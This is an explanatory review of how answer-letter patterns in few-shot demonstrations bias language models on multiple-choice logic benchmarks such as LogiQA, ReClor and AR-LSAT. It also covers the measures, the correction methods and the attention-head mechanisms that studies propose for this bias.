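# How answer patterns in few-shot examples bias language models on logic tests, and how to control for it

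## What a few-shot logic test is, and where answer patterns enter

Few-shot prompting places a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question a language model has to answer. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The demonstrations change those probabilities without changing the model itself. Researchers often test logical reasoning this way, using multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The demonstrations are meant to convey the task and the answer format, but they also contain a short series of correct letters, which can shift the model's next choice even though it has no bearing on the logic. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described such shifts in GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, on tasks like judging whether a film review is positive.

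A small invented prompt has all the parts:

```
Every clerk in the office cycles to work. Nadia does not cycle
to work. What follows?
A. Nadia is a clerk in the office.
B. Nadia is not a clerk in the office.
C. Nadia drives to work.
D. Only clerks cycle to work.
Answer: B

Four boxes stand in a row. Red is left of blue, blue is left of
green, and green is left of white. Which is second from the left?
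A. Red
B. Blue
C. Green
D. White
Answer: B

If it is raining, the match is off. The match is not off.
What follows?
A. It is raining.
B. Whenever it is dry, the match is on.
C. Rain is on the way.
D. It is not raining.
Answer:
```

The last question is the test question. The two before it are demonstrations, so this is a two-shot prompt. A prompt with k demonstrations is k-shot, and one with none is zero-shot. An answer key is the list of correct letters for a set of questions, and the key for these demonstrations is B, B. The correct answer to the test question is D. Option B contains a familiar fallacy (rain stops the match, so dry weather must guarantee it), and B is also the correct answer to both demonstrations. A model that picks B may have reasoned badly or may have repeated the letter, and one wrong answer isn't enough to tell which.

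*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) splits a test protocol into four components where bias can enter: the demonstrations, the option labels, the order of the options, and the rule that turns the model's output into an answer. The prompt above fixes only the first three.

### The tests

For *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) collected 8,678 questions from China's civil service examination and hired translators to put them into English. Each question has a short passage and four options, and the answer follows by deduction from statements of the form "all", "if", "only if" or "either/or". Postgraduate students averaged 86% on a sample, while the best model at the time scored about 35%. The name LogiQA now covers several versions of the test. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later one with 15,937 entries in Chinese and English. EvalScope, a current testing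 toolkit, lists 651 test questions on its *LogiQA* page, where the original test set had 867. Its default is zero-shot, so a LogiQA score may not involve any few-shot examples.

*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 questions from the GMAT and the LSAT (American admission tests for business and law schools) and from practice exams. A typical question gives a short argument and asks for its flaw or the assumption it needs. The original questions had five answer options. Yu and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted a wrong one from each question, leaving four.

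The LSAT supplies two kinds of logic question. Logic games, officially called "analytical reasoning", give a list of rules about some people or objects and ask what could or must be true. For example, a game might have seven directors sitting on two committees, with a rule that two of them may not sit together. *AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) collects 2,046 of these questions, each with five options, from exams held between 1991 and 2016. The Law School Admission Council dropped the games from the exam starting in August 2024 (Malik, 2024, *Lost in the Logic*), but old games are still used to test models. The second kind, logical reasoning, uses short arguments in ordinary language and made up about half of past exams, according to *From LSAT* (2021). These questions overlap with those in ReClor, which also drew on the LSAT.

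Strong models answer almost every question on the current LSAT correctly. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports that one model answered all 77 questions of the April 2025 exam correctly, and that five of six frontier models exceeded 97% on 1,037 older questions. Ku used no few-shot examples, and shuffling the answer options made no significant difference.

BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), its compilers kept tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. The logical deduction tasks ask for the order of three, five or seven objects. *FSLI* (2025) quotes one about the ages of three vehicles at a car show. The three-object example in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) has three lettered options,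 so random guessing would be right a third of the time on average. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, and that logical deduction needed only a few simple steps.

### Three ways of reading an answer

The way to read an answer that takes the least compute is to stop the prompt after "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's choice. This method is also the most directly exposed to a pattern in the demonstrations, because the model has to supply the same kind of token that followed "Answer:" in each of them. However, it gives the tester probabilities that can be corrected. Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" to mean rescaling these probabilities to cancel an estimated preference. (In statistics,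 the word usually means the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.) The method often can't be used with closed models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, used probabilities for open models and had to read the generated text of closed ones.

Alternatively, the model writes out its reasoning, a chain of thought, and the tester looks for the letter at the end. Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before every answer. The next-token comparison doesn't work here because the answer comes after free text, and extracting it from that text introduces errors. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had people read 1,000 answers by eight small models to questions from a knowledge test, and compared their readings with automatic ones. Simple pattern matching agreed with the human readers almost perfectly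 when the prompt prescribed a format (97.9 on a scale where 100 is full agreement), but only at 84.3 after a chain of thought. Models trained to extract answers did better there, at around 90. Some apparent wrong choices after a chain of thought are therefore extraction errors.

The remaining method does without letters. The tester appends the full text of each option to the question, separately, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

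score(option) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the option)

In cloze scoring, the option with the highest score is taken as the model's answer, usually after a correction for length, because each additional token lowers the sum of log-probabilities. Each option is scored without the others in the prompt, so their order cannot affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. Demonstrations in the same format end in a sentence, so they contain no series of answer letters for the model to repeat.

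Cloze scoring prevents the letters and order of the options from affecting the result. However, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues that the score mixes up how likely a text is as the answer with how likely it is as a piece of language. This matters for logic questions, where a wrong option can be an ordinary sentence and the right one can be awkward. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found cloze scoring more informative for small models early in training, with lettered options increasingly competitive for larger models. They also tried a hybrid that lists the options without letters and scores their full text. The order of the options can matter again in that format, but letters still cannot.

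### What can pull an answer towards a letter

Both demonstrations in the sample prompt have the answer B, so two biases could each push a model towards B. Majority label bias is the tendency to give the answer that occurs most often among the demonstrations, and recency bias is the tendency to give the answer of the last ones. To separate them, a tester needs an answer key in which the most common answer differs from the last, such as B, B, B, A, where majority label bias favours B and recency bias favours A.

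The position of the correct option also has an influence, which is harder to isolate because in an ordinary list B is always second and D always last. A model may have a letter prior, which is a preference for an option letter regardless of the option's text, or a position bias, which is a preference for a place in the list regardless of its letter. *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from scientific papers, had this problem. The system chose D too often, but D was also the last option, so a single ordering could not show whether the letter or the position was responsible. *PageRecall* therefore moved the option texts between the letters and took a majority vote. This weakens either preference but doesn't show which one was present, because the letters stayed in the same places. Nowak and colleagues replaced every letter with a dash, which removes the letters while keeping the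 positions.

Some of these preferences exist before the model sees any demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured answers that are common in its training text, regardless of the prompt. A model that chooses B in 40% of its answers after a run of demonstrations with the answer B might choose B in 35% without them. In that case, the demonstrations account for only the 5-point difference, and comparing the 40% with an even split among the letters would misjudge their effect.

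Clues in the wording of the options are a separate problem. Yu and colleagues found that models could answer some ReClor questions from the options alone, and that correct options were slightly longer than wrong ones. These clues stay with an option when a tester moves it to another letter, so no measure against letter patterns removes them.

### What a balanced answer key hides

The usual safeguard is to spread the test's correct answers evenly over the letters. *Deep Manifold Learning for Reading Comprehension and Logical Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports an almost even spread in ReClor's training and validation questions, with 1,299, 1,288, 1,283 and 1,268 correct answers in the four positions. The demonstrations get less attention. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the designers of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, shuffled the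 correct options to spread them evenly, but that the letters in the demonstrations may still be uneven.

How much a balanced test key protects against bias depends on how the pattern affects the model's answers. The pattern may affect only questions where the model has no clear preference between answers, which is a tie-breaking effect. Or it may change answers that would otherwise have been correct, which is an overriding effect. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

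Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks the correct option wherever it appears. It guesses on the other 40%. Because the demonstrations favour A, it guesses A in 70% of these cases and each other letter in 10%. If the correct answer is always A, the model scores 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88%. If it is always B, always C or always D, the model scores 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 64%. If each letter is correct equally often, the model averages (88 + 3 × 64) / 4 = 70%, the same score as a model that knows the same 60% and guesses evenly.

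If the pattern also overrides some of the model's knowledge, the model might answer A on 20% of the questions it knew whose correct letter is not A. Knowledge then contributes 48 points instead of 60 on the non-A questions, and the score there falls to 48 + 4 = 52%. The score on questions whose correct letter is A stays at 88%, so the balanced average is (88 + 3 × 52) / 4 = 61%.

| Correct letter | Even guessing | Tie-breaking only | Tie-breaking and overriding |
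|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| B, C or D | 70% | 64% | 52% |
| Balanced key | 70% | 70% | 61% |
| Placement range | 0 points | 24 points | 36 points |

The last row is the placement range, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when the tester moves every correct answer to one letter, then to the next. Li and colleagues use it as their measure of position bias. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give the general form of the sum behind the table:

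accuracy with the key at letter j = S + F × h(j)

Here S is the share of questions the model gets right under every placement, F is the share on which its chosen option changes with the order (the flip rate), and h(j) is its accuracy on the questions in F when the correct option is at position j. If each guess in the example keeps the same letter when the options move, the tie-breaking column has S = 60%, F = 40%, h(A) = 0.7 and h(j) = 0.1 for every other position.

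The formula also explains why the average did not move. If the model always answers a question with the same letter, it is right under one of the four placements of the correct answer. Its accuracy over a balanced key is therefore 25%, the same as guessing evenly, so a lean toward any letter among pure guesses does not change the average. When the pattern overrides an answer the model would otherwise get right, accuracy on that question falls from 100% to 25%. This happened on 12% of the questions, and the 75-point drop on each accounts for the entire nine-point fall.

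The effects of the lean cancel out only to the extent that the correct answers are spread evenly across the options. If 40% of them were at A, the tie-breaking model would score 73.6%, higher than an otherwise identical model without the lean. On ReClor's key, the same lean would change the score by less than a tenth of a point. The effect also depends on the share of questions the model can't decide. A model that can work out 98% of the answers and guesses the rest with the same lean has a placement range of 1.2 points, compared with 24 here.

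Real models seldom divide so cleanly between knowing and guessing. A model that has narrowed a question to two options and leans slightly towards the right one loses some accuracy when a pattern determines its answer instead, and this small loss shows up on a test with a balanced key. Some evidence suggests that answers change mainly on such undecided questions. Across 41 open models and 12 tests, including LogiQA, Ok and colleagues found that the answers that changed with the order of the options were mostly those where the two leading options had been close in probability. Their experiments varied the order of options, not the letters in demonstrations, so it is plausible but not established that demonstration patterns also break ties.

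A balanced test key therefore hides the tie-breaking effect and exposes only the overriding effect, which lowers the score. But the lower score alone is not enough to identify the cause, because a model that knew 48% of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest would also score 48 + 52 / 4 = 61%.

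## How the frequency and order of demonstration answers shift predictions

Most measurements of these shifts come from classification tasks, not logic tests. In SST-2, a typical example, the model labels sentences from film reviews as Positive or Negative. The answers in these tasks are meaningful words, and few of the tasks require deduction. The results show that majority label bias and recency bias can be large, but their size may differ on logic questions with lettered options.

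### Majority label bias and recency bias in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues identified both biases in experiments on GPT-2 and on GPT-3 models with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. They drew ten sets of four reviews from SST-2 and tested the smallest GPT-3 on all 24 orders of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With only two demonstrations, the model scored 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one and 51.3% when the same two reviews were reversed.

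They then varied the number of positive demonstrations among the four, and their order, and counted how often the model answered Positive on a balanced set of test reviews. When one answer was more common among the demonstrations, the model gave it far too often. The model also showed a recency bias, strongly favouring Negative when two positive demonstrations were followed by two negative ones. In a prompt with three positive demonstrations followed by one negative, the two biases favoured different answers. Nearly 90% of the predictions were Negative, so recency bias was clearly stronger in that prompt. Because half of the test reviews were positive, a model that answers Negative 90% of the time cannot score above 60%.

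Following the majority can be reasonable, because the demonstrations are evidence about how common each answer is. Suppose a reader initially considers every possible share of positive reviews equally likely, then sees three positive reviews and one negative. By Bayes' rule, the reader should expect the next review to be positive with probability (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%. GPT-3 answered Positive only about 10% of the time. Learning how common each answer is could therefore explain some majority label bias, but not this result. On a logic test, the letters in the demonstrations are useful evidence only if the test's answer key is uneven in the same way.

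The biases mostly shifted the model's probabilities up or down together. For one prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive. Zhao and colleagues calculated that raising the threshold for a positive label from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate, so the model still separated the reviews well. Their correction method, contextual calibration, is based on this observation. The observation also suggests that tie-breaking and overriding may be the same process at different strengths. A small shift changes only answers that were nearly tied, while a large one also changes answers the model would otherwise have got right.

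The effect also appeared beyond two-label choices, in a test of fact retrieval. GPT-3 completed statements such as "Obama was born in" after seeing four completed examples. Of its predictions, 50.2% repeated one of the four demonstration answers, but only 24.7% should have. The model overused the first two demonstration answers by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and the last two by 14.3 and 16.1.

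### Why one demonstration can be worse than none

In a one-shot prompt, the only answer shown is both the most frequent and the most recent, so both biases favour it. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy often fell when they went from zero-shot to one-shot prompts, and that the model frequently repeated the demonstration's answer. The figures below come from three tasks: sorting news stories by topic (AG News), questions by the type of answer they ask for (TREC), and encyclopaedia entries by category (DBPedia).

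| Task | Classes | GPT-3 2.7B, zero-shot | GPT-3 2.7B, one-shot | GPT-3 175B, zero-shot | GPT-3 175B, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 44.7% | 33.0% | 43.9% | 62.1% |
| TREC | 6 | 31.0% | 24.3% | 47.4% | 57.7% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 36.0% | 25.9% | 22.0% | 79.3% |

By a rough calculation, the small model's accuracy would drop this much if it repeated the demonstration's class on 35% of the questions, regardless of difficulty, and answered the others as well as before. DBPedia's 14 classes are equally common, so repeating the demonstration's class is right on one question in 14, or 7.1%. Accuracy would then be 0.65 × 36.0 + 0.35 × 7.1 = 25.9%, which is the measured figure. The calculation leaves out whatever the demonstration teaches, such as the format of the answer. In the largest GPT-3, that benefit evidently outweighed the harm from repetition, since accuracy rose on all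 three tasks.

More recently, *Delta-KNN* (2025), a paper on detecting Alzheimer's disease, reports that most ways of choosing a single demonstration gave much lower accuracy than zero-shot prompting. It names an uneven distribution of answers as the likely cause but does not test this separately. On one of its two datasets, few-shot prompting did better than zero-shot only with four or more demonstrations.

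### The order of the answers and the order of the texts

The "order" of demonstrations can mean the series of answers or the sequence of the texts that carry them. Two positive reviews and two negative ones can stand in 24 different orders, but these contain only six answer patterns:

```
PPNN   PNPN   PNNP   NPPN   NPNP   NNPP
```

Each pattern covers four of the 24 orders. Swapping the two positive reviews changes only the order of the texts, while swapping a positive review with a negative one also changes the order of the answers. In a sentiment task with truthful labels, a tester can't change the answer sequence without moving or replacing a text, because a positive review must be labeled Positive. In a multiple-choice task, however, a tester can change the answer sequence by moving a demonstration's correct option from B to D, without moving the demonstration itself.

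Zhao and colleagues moved whole demonstrations both when they tried all 24 orders and when they reversed the pair of reviews. The resulting ranges of accuracy therefore reflect the order of both the answers and the texts. They also varied the number of positive reviews to test the effect of the answers, but this required changing the texts too.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied the order of both whole demonstrations and their answers. They tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 reviews, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave accuracies above 85% and others about 50%. Larger models varied less on this task, but not on every task. Across different example sets and orders, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points on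 SST-2, but 7.3 points on a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

Good orders did not transfer from one model to another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders by accuracy and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3.

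The rankings of the six answer patterns also seemed to vary randomly from model to model. If recency bias worked the same way everywhere, the patterns that end with the same answer twice should have done badly in every model. However, with only six patterns, a moderate tendency common to all the models could easily have gone unnoticed. Even unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

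Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the whole block of demonstrations to different places around the instructions and the question, without changing the demonstrations' answers or their order. In ten open models, accuracy was highest and most stable with the block at the start of the prompt, with gains of up to 6 points. Smaller models were the most sensitive to the block's position.

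### Choosing an order without labelled questions

Most of the bad orders in Lu and colleagues' experiments led to very uneven predictions, with one answer far too common. They used this to pick better orders without any labelled questions beyond the demonstrations:

1. List every possible order of the demonstrations, which makes 24 for a four-shot prompt.
2. Give the model each order as a prompt and let it write another example in the same style. Keep the text of the example and discard its label, which may be wrong. The texts collected in this way form a "probing set".
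3. Under each order, have the model classify every text in the probing set, and record the share p of predictions that goes to each answer.
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares, which is highest when the answers are equally common:

```
entropy = − Σ p(answer) × log p(answer)
```

5. Rank the orders by entropy and keep the top four.

For example, if the model labels 12 of 24 probing texts positive and 12 negative under one order, that order has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). An order that leads to 22 positive and 2 negative predictions has an entropy of 0.29 and ranks lower. Lu and colleagues also tried a variant that averages the entropy of the model's probabilities for each text. It gives low scores to orders that make the model very confident about every text.

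Over eleven classification tasks, the first version improved accuracy by an average of 13% relative to using all orders, and the variant improved it by 9.6%. With the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 74.5% to 84.8%. The four best orders, chosen using the correct answers, averaged 88.9%. The largest GPT-3 scored 93.9% with or without the method.

A model that guesses evenly would get the highest possible entropy even if many of its answers were wrong, so the method needs a model that already has some ability at the task. Of the eleven tasks, RTE and CB are the closest to logic because the model must decide whether one statement follows from another. GPT-2 scored near chance on both, and choosing an order helped very little. For the largest GPT-3, it raised the score from 75.1% to 79.9% on CB but only from 70.8% to 71.8% on RTE.

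### Ordering compared with choosing the demonstrations

Researchers have generally put more effort into choosing good demonstrations than into ordering them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured whether this emphasis makes sense. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tested each set in ten orders, which gave 100 accuracies per model. To apply "the same order" to different sets, they sorted the demonstrations by answer and then alphabetically, and rearranged every sorted list in the same ten ways. (For tasks with free-form answers, they sorted alphabetically only.)

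They calculated two sensitivities from each grid. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten sets in one order, averaged over the orders. The 15 models were GPT-5-nano, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The tasks included four kinds of topic or location labelling, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and mathematics problems from GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). Each prompt had 8 to 28 demonstrations.

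Sensitivity to the selection of examples averaged 2.25 percentage points and sensitivity to their order averaged 1.97, so selection mattered only about 14% more. The difference was 9% for classification tasks, which Li and colleagues took to include MMLU, and 46% for tasks with free-form answers. MMLU was the only task in the main results with lettered options, and its sensitivity was 2.1 points for selection and 1.7 for order. GPT-5-nano was slightly more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to selection (2.0).

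Li and colleagues used twice as many demonstrations as there were classes. If each class supplied two, rearranging the sorted lists in the same way produced the same sequence of answers in every set. Selection sensitivity on the classification tasks would then come only from the texts, while order sensitivity would come from both the texts and the answers. Whether or not the classes were balanced, the experiment cannot show how much of the order effect came from the answers, because Li and colleagues moved whole demonstrations.

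A standard deviation of 2 points is small next to the 39-point range in GPT-3, since ten random orders with that standard deviation would typically fall within about 6 points of each other. However, the tasks and prompt lengths differ, and some cases are much more extreme than the average. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, averaged 32.6% on DBPedia over 128 random orders but reached 63.7% with an order chosen for its accuracy on separate questions.

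That choice used a development set, which consists of questions outside the test whose answers are known. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on the development set was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order found in hindsight, and about 250 development questions were sufficient. The benefit did not carry over to other tasks. Over nine models, accuracy on GSM8K was 43.9% with an order chosen for GSM8K and 40.0% with an order chosen for MATH, the same as with the average order. A tester who wants a good order would therefore have to repeat the search for each new test and, given Lu and colleagues' results, probably for each new model.

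### Answer frequency in newer models

Majority label bias also appeared in large commercial models from 2024. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether pictures of skin lesions showed a malignant growth. As they raised the share of demonstrations with a positive diagnosis, keeping the total number constant, the share of positive predictions rose almost linearly. The same happened when GPT-4o and Gemini looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, except when every demonstration was positive. Claude was excluded from the X-ray results because it declined to answer too many of the questions. Xu and colleagues describe this bias as learning base rates from the prompt, and recommend that the demonstrations contain each answer about as often as it occurs in the target cases.

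The response to an uneven set of demonstrations can also be lopsided. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether another model's answers to questions about videos were correct. The prompt contained four sample verdicts. They compared the judge's acceptance rate with that of human annotators on two sets of 200 answers:

| Sample verdicts | First set accepted | Second set accepted |
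|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (two versions) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most demonstration answers were Yes, acceptance rose to 20 to 30 points above the human rate, while a majority of No answers had no visible effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards Yes, so the No examples first had to cancel this lean. This does not fully explain the result, because even a partial cancellation should have pushed acceptance below its level with balanced examples. Only one set of demonstrations had a Yes majority, and its mix of question types differed from that of the others. Prompts with a single demonstration give some support for an effect of the answer, since acceptance rates were 5 and 7 points higher after a Yes than after a No. The direction of the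 effect is therefore more certain than its size or whether only Yes majorities shift acceptance.

The largest effects occur when all the demonstrations have the same answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models (not trained to follow instructions) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as deciding whether a description fits a dog or a cat. After eight demonstrations labelled "cat", the models labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% after a balanced prompt. In the largest model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the dog descriptions was still 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but fell to zero when all eight were. These figures cover only questions whose correct answer was "dog", so a test with equal numbers of dogs and cats would show a smaller drop in accuracy.

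The result was just as extreme with four possible answers, as in most multiple-choice tests. Three models that scored between 78% and 92% after balanced demonstrations got none of the test items right when all eight demonstrations had the same wrong label. With randomly assigned labels, their accuracy fell only to between 45% and 73%. Repeating the same label therefore did more harm than using incorrect labels.

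Liu also found that a single demonstration with the other label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, just before the question, but made no difference when it came first. GPT-3 showed a weaker form of this pattern when given three positive reviews and one negative. However, in an instruction-tuned version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, putting the prompt into the model's usual chat format reduced the gap between uniform and balanced labels to 18 points.

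### When recency bias fails to predict the answer

Using each answer equally often in the demonstrations removes majority label bias, but it doesn't guarantee balanced predictions. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) arranged the same balanced demonstrations in several ways. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, which write text from left to right, and three diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. On film reviews with eight demonstrations that alternated between positive and negative, Llama answered Positive 91% of the time and Qwen 88%. The last demonstration was negative, so recency bias would have favoured Negative.

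Guo and Yuan then replaced "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary word pairs. When the demonstration answers alternated between "ancient" and "modern", Llama answered "ancient" 98% of the time. When identical answers were grouped together, all five models mostly answered "modern". Reordering the demonstrations reversed Llama's preferred answer, even though both arrangements contained the same demonstrations and ended with "modern". Each text again moved with its answer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of answer order from that of text order.

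For some pairs of words, the arrangement made hardly any difference. With "circle" and "square", all the models answered "circle" in nearly every condition, and they already favored it without demonstrations. In 33 of the 45 cases where a model settled on one word regardless of the review, it chose the word it had preferred zero-shot. Recency bias is therefore best treated as a common tendency, and researchers need to check its direction for each model and set of answers.

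### Prompts with dozens or hundreds of demonstrations

Adding a few more demonstrations does not reliably reduce these effects. Zhao and colleagues still found large differences between prompts with 16 demonstrations, and in Liu's smallest-scale test of longer prompts, a model with 1 billion parameters got every item wrong after 16 identical labels. Random reordering changes fewer predictions when prompts are much longer. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) shuffled the demonstrations for five classification tasks and found that the share of predictions that changed was less than half as large with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10.

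By contrast, sorting the demonstrations by answer did more harm in longer prompts. On a task with 151 possible user requests, it made little difference in short prompts but lowered the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 by as much as 25.7 points with 1,169 demonstrations. Random shuffles of a long list nearly always leave the answers well mixed, so stability under shuffling doesn't prove that a model ignores the answer pattern. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model needs demonstrations with different answers to be near each other to make good use of them. Recency bias could also contribute, since a sorted list of this length ends with roughly eight demonstrations that share an answer.

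Adding demonstrations may not make accuracy more stable on reasoning tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 demonstrations that included written reasoning. They tried five random orders of the same demonstrations on mathematics problems and on questions about detective stories. The spread in accuracy across orders grew as they added demonstrations, in both ordinary and reasoning models, but it stayed low on classification tasks. Reordering moved each question together with its reasoning and answer, and the answers to the mathematics problems were numbers or expressions. The growing spread may therefore come from the order of the reasoning and not from repeated answers.

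## Why a model repeats the answers it has been shown

Majority label bias and recency bias have two main explanations. The mechanical explanation is that parts of the model copy answers from the demonstrations into the prediction. The statistical explanation is that demonstrations are evidence about how common each answer is, and a model that is unsure about a question should use that evidence. Both predict that a frequent answer becomes more likely. However, if the model only counts answers, the statistical explanation doesn't show why their order would matter, or why a common answer would displace one that the model can work out.

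### How a model can copy an answer

A language model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads, of which a model has hundreds or thousands, move information between tokens. A head at the last token gives each token i a score s_i and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the last token's vector, which the model uses to predict the next token.

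Suppose an attention head attends only to the demonstration answers and scores them equally. If the answers are A, A, B, B, each token has a weight of 1/4, so A and B total 1/2 each. If one A is removed, each remaining token has a weight of 1/3, and B's total rises to 2/3. Position can also change these totals. In the series B, B, B, A, the final A outweighs the three Bs combined only if its weight is more than three times that of each B.

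Induction heads are the best-known copying mechanism. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, if a text contains X followed by Y and later contains X again, an induction head predicts Y. This takes two layers. A head in the earlier layer adds information about X to the vector of the next token, Y. At the second X, the induction head in the later layer uses this information to find Y and copy it. A few-shot prompt ends with the same "Answer:" that precedes each demonstration letter, so an induction head could find all these letters without using the content of any question.

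Experiments that switch off attention heads support the idea that induction heads help models copy, but these heads don't fully explain few-shot learning. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), switching off the strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B made the model miss more items that contained a repetition pattern. The effect on other items differed between Llama and Qwen models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing "function-vector heads", which carry a compact description of the task, reduced few-shot performance on 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did.

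### Removing and reordering demonstrations

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, traced both biases to particular heads in GPT-J and Llama-7B, models from 2021 and 2023. They used five sentence classification datasets and replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that the models could learn what the labels meant only from the demonstrations. A typical prompt had this form:

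```
S0: bar   S1: bar   S2: foo   S3: foo   S4:
```

S0 and S1 are sentences from one class, while S2, S3 and the test sentence S4 are from the other, so the correct answer is "foo".

In each model, Yu and Ananiadou found six heads that strongly promoted "foo" and six that promoted "bar". In Llama-7B, these twelve make up about 1% of the heads. Switching off the six heads for the correct label lowered accuracy, averaged over both labels and both models, from 87.6% to 24.4%, while switching off the six for the wrong label raised it to about 99%. Each group therefore promotes its own label even when that label is wrong.

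Almost all of the label information in these heads came from the label tokens. When Yu and Ananiadou swapped the demonstration labels so that "bar" became correct, the "foo" heads' attention to "foo" fell by 22% in Llama and 43% in GPT-J, while the "bar" heads' attention to "bar" rose by 91% in Llama and 86% in GPT-J. They concluded that these heads compare the test sentence with each demonstration and copy more from the labels of similar demonstrations.

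Removing S3 and its label left two "bar" demonstrations and one "foo", which made it possible to study majority label bias. Total attention to "foo" fell and total attention to "bar" rose in both models, as in the example with equal scores. The last demonstration was still labeled "foo", so a change in the last label cannot explain the shift.

To test recency bias, Yu and Ananiadou kept all four demonstrations but moved the two labelled "foo" to the front. Attention again shifted from "foo" to "bar". They suspected that the cause was the positional information that enters every attention score. When they removed its influence from the twelve heads, attention to late labels fell and attention to early labels rose, but some of the difference between the two orders remained. They attributed the rest to earlier layers, where the last token may already have taken in more information from nearby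 demonstrations, but did not test this.

They also tried to reduce the biases. Boosting the rarer label's contribution reduced the accuracy changes caused by a missing demonstration by 29% in Llama and 15% in GPT-J. This is weak evidence of where the bias comes from, because boosting the rarer label would counter majority label bias whatever its cause. Removing the position information, which is a better test, reduced the spread in accuracy across four orders by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J. Attention in these heads therefore contributes to recency bias, but most of the bias has other sources.

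Attention heads in the same layer can differ in whether they favour later demonstrations. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared two heads in one layer of Llama-2 7B, using prompts with one positive and one negative film review. One head gave much more weight to the last review, whichever label it had. The other weighted the two reviews about equally on average and tended to favour the one whose label matched the test review. Using the second head's attention alone would have classified 35 of 40 test reviews correctly.

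### Readers and brakes in newer models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) finds a similar mechanism in the base versions of three more recent models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in tests that mostly used invented labels. In all three, each label token carries both the label and the class of the sentence before it. "Reader" attention heads at the last token then copy the labels whose class matches that of the test sentence. Qwen3-4B has about ninety readers, and no single one is essential. Removing twenty of them roughly halved the odds of the correct label against the wrong one, while removing twenty random heads made almost no difference.

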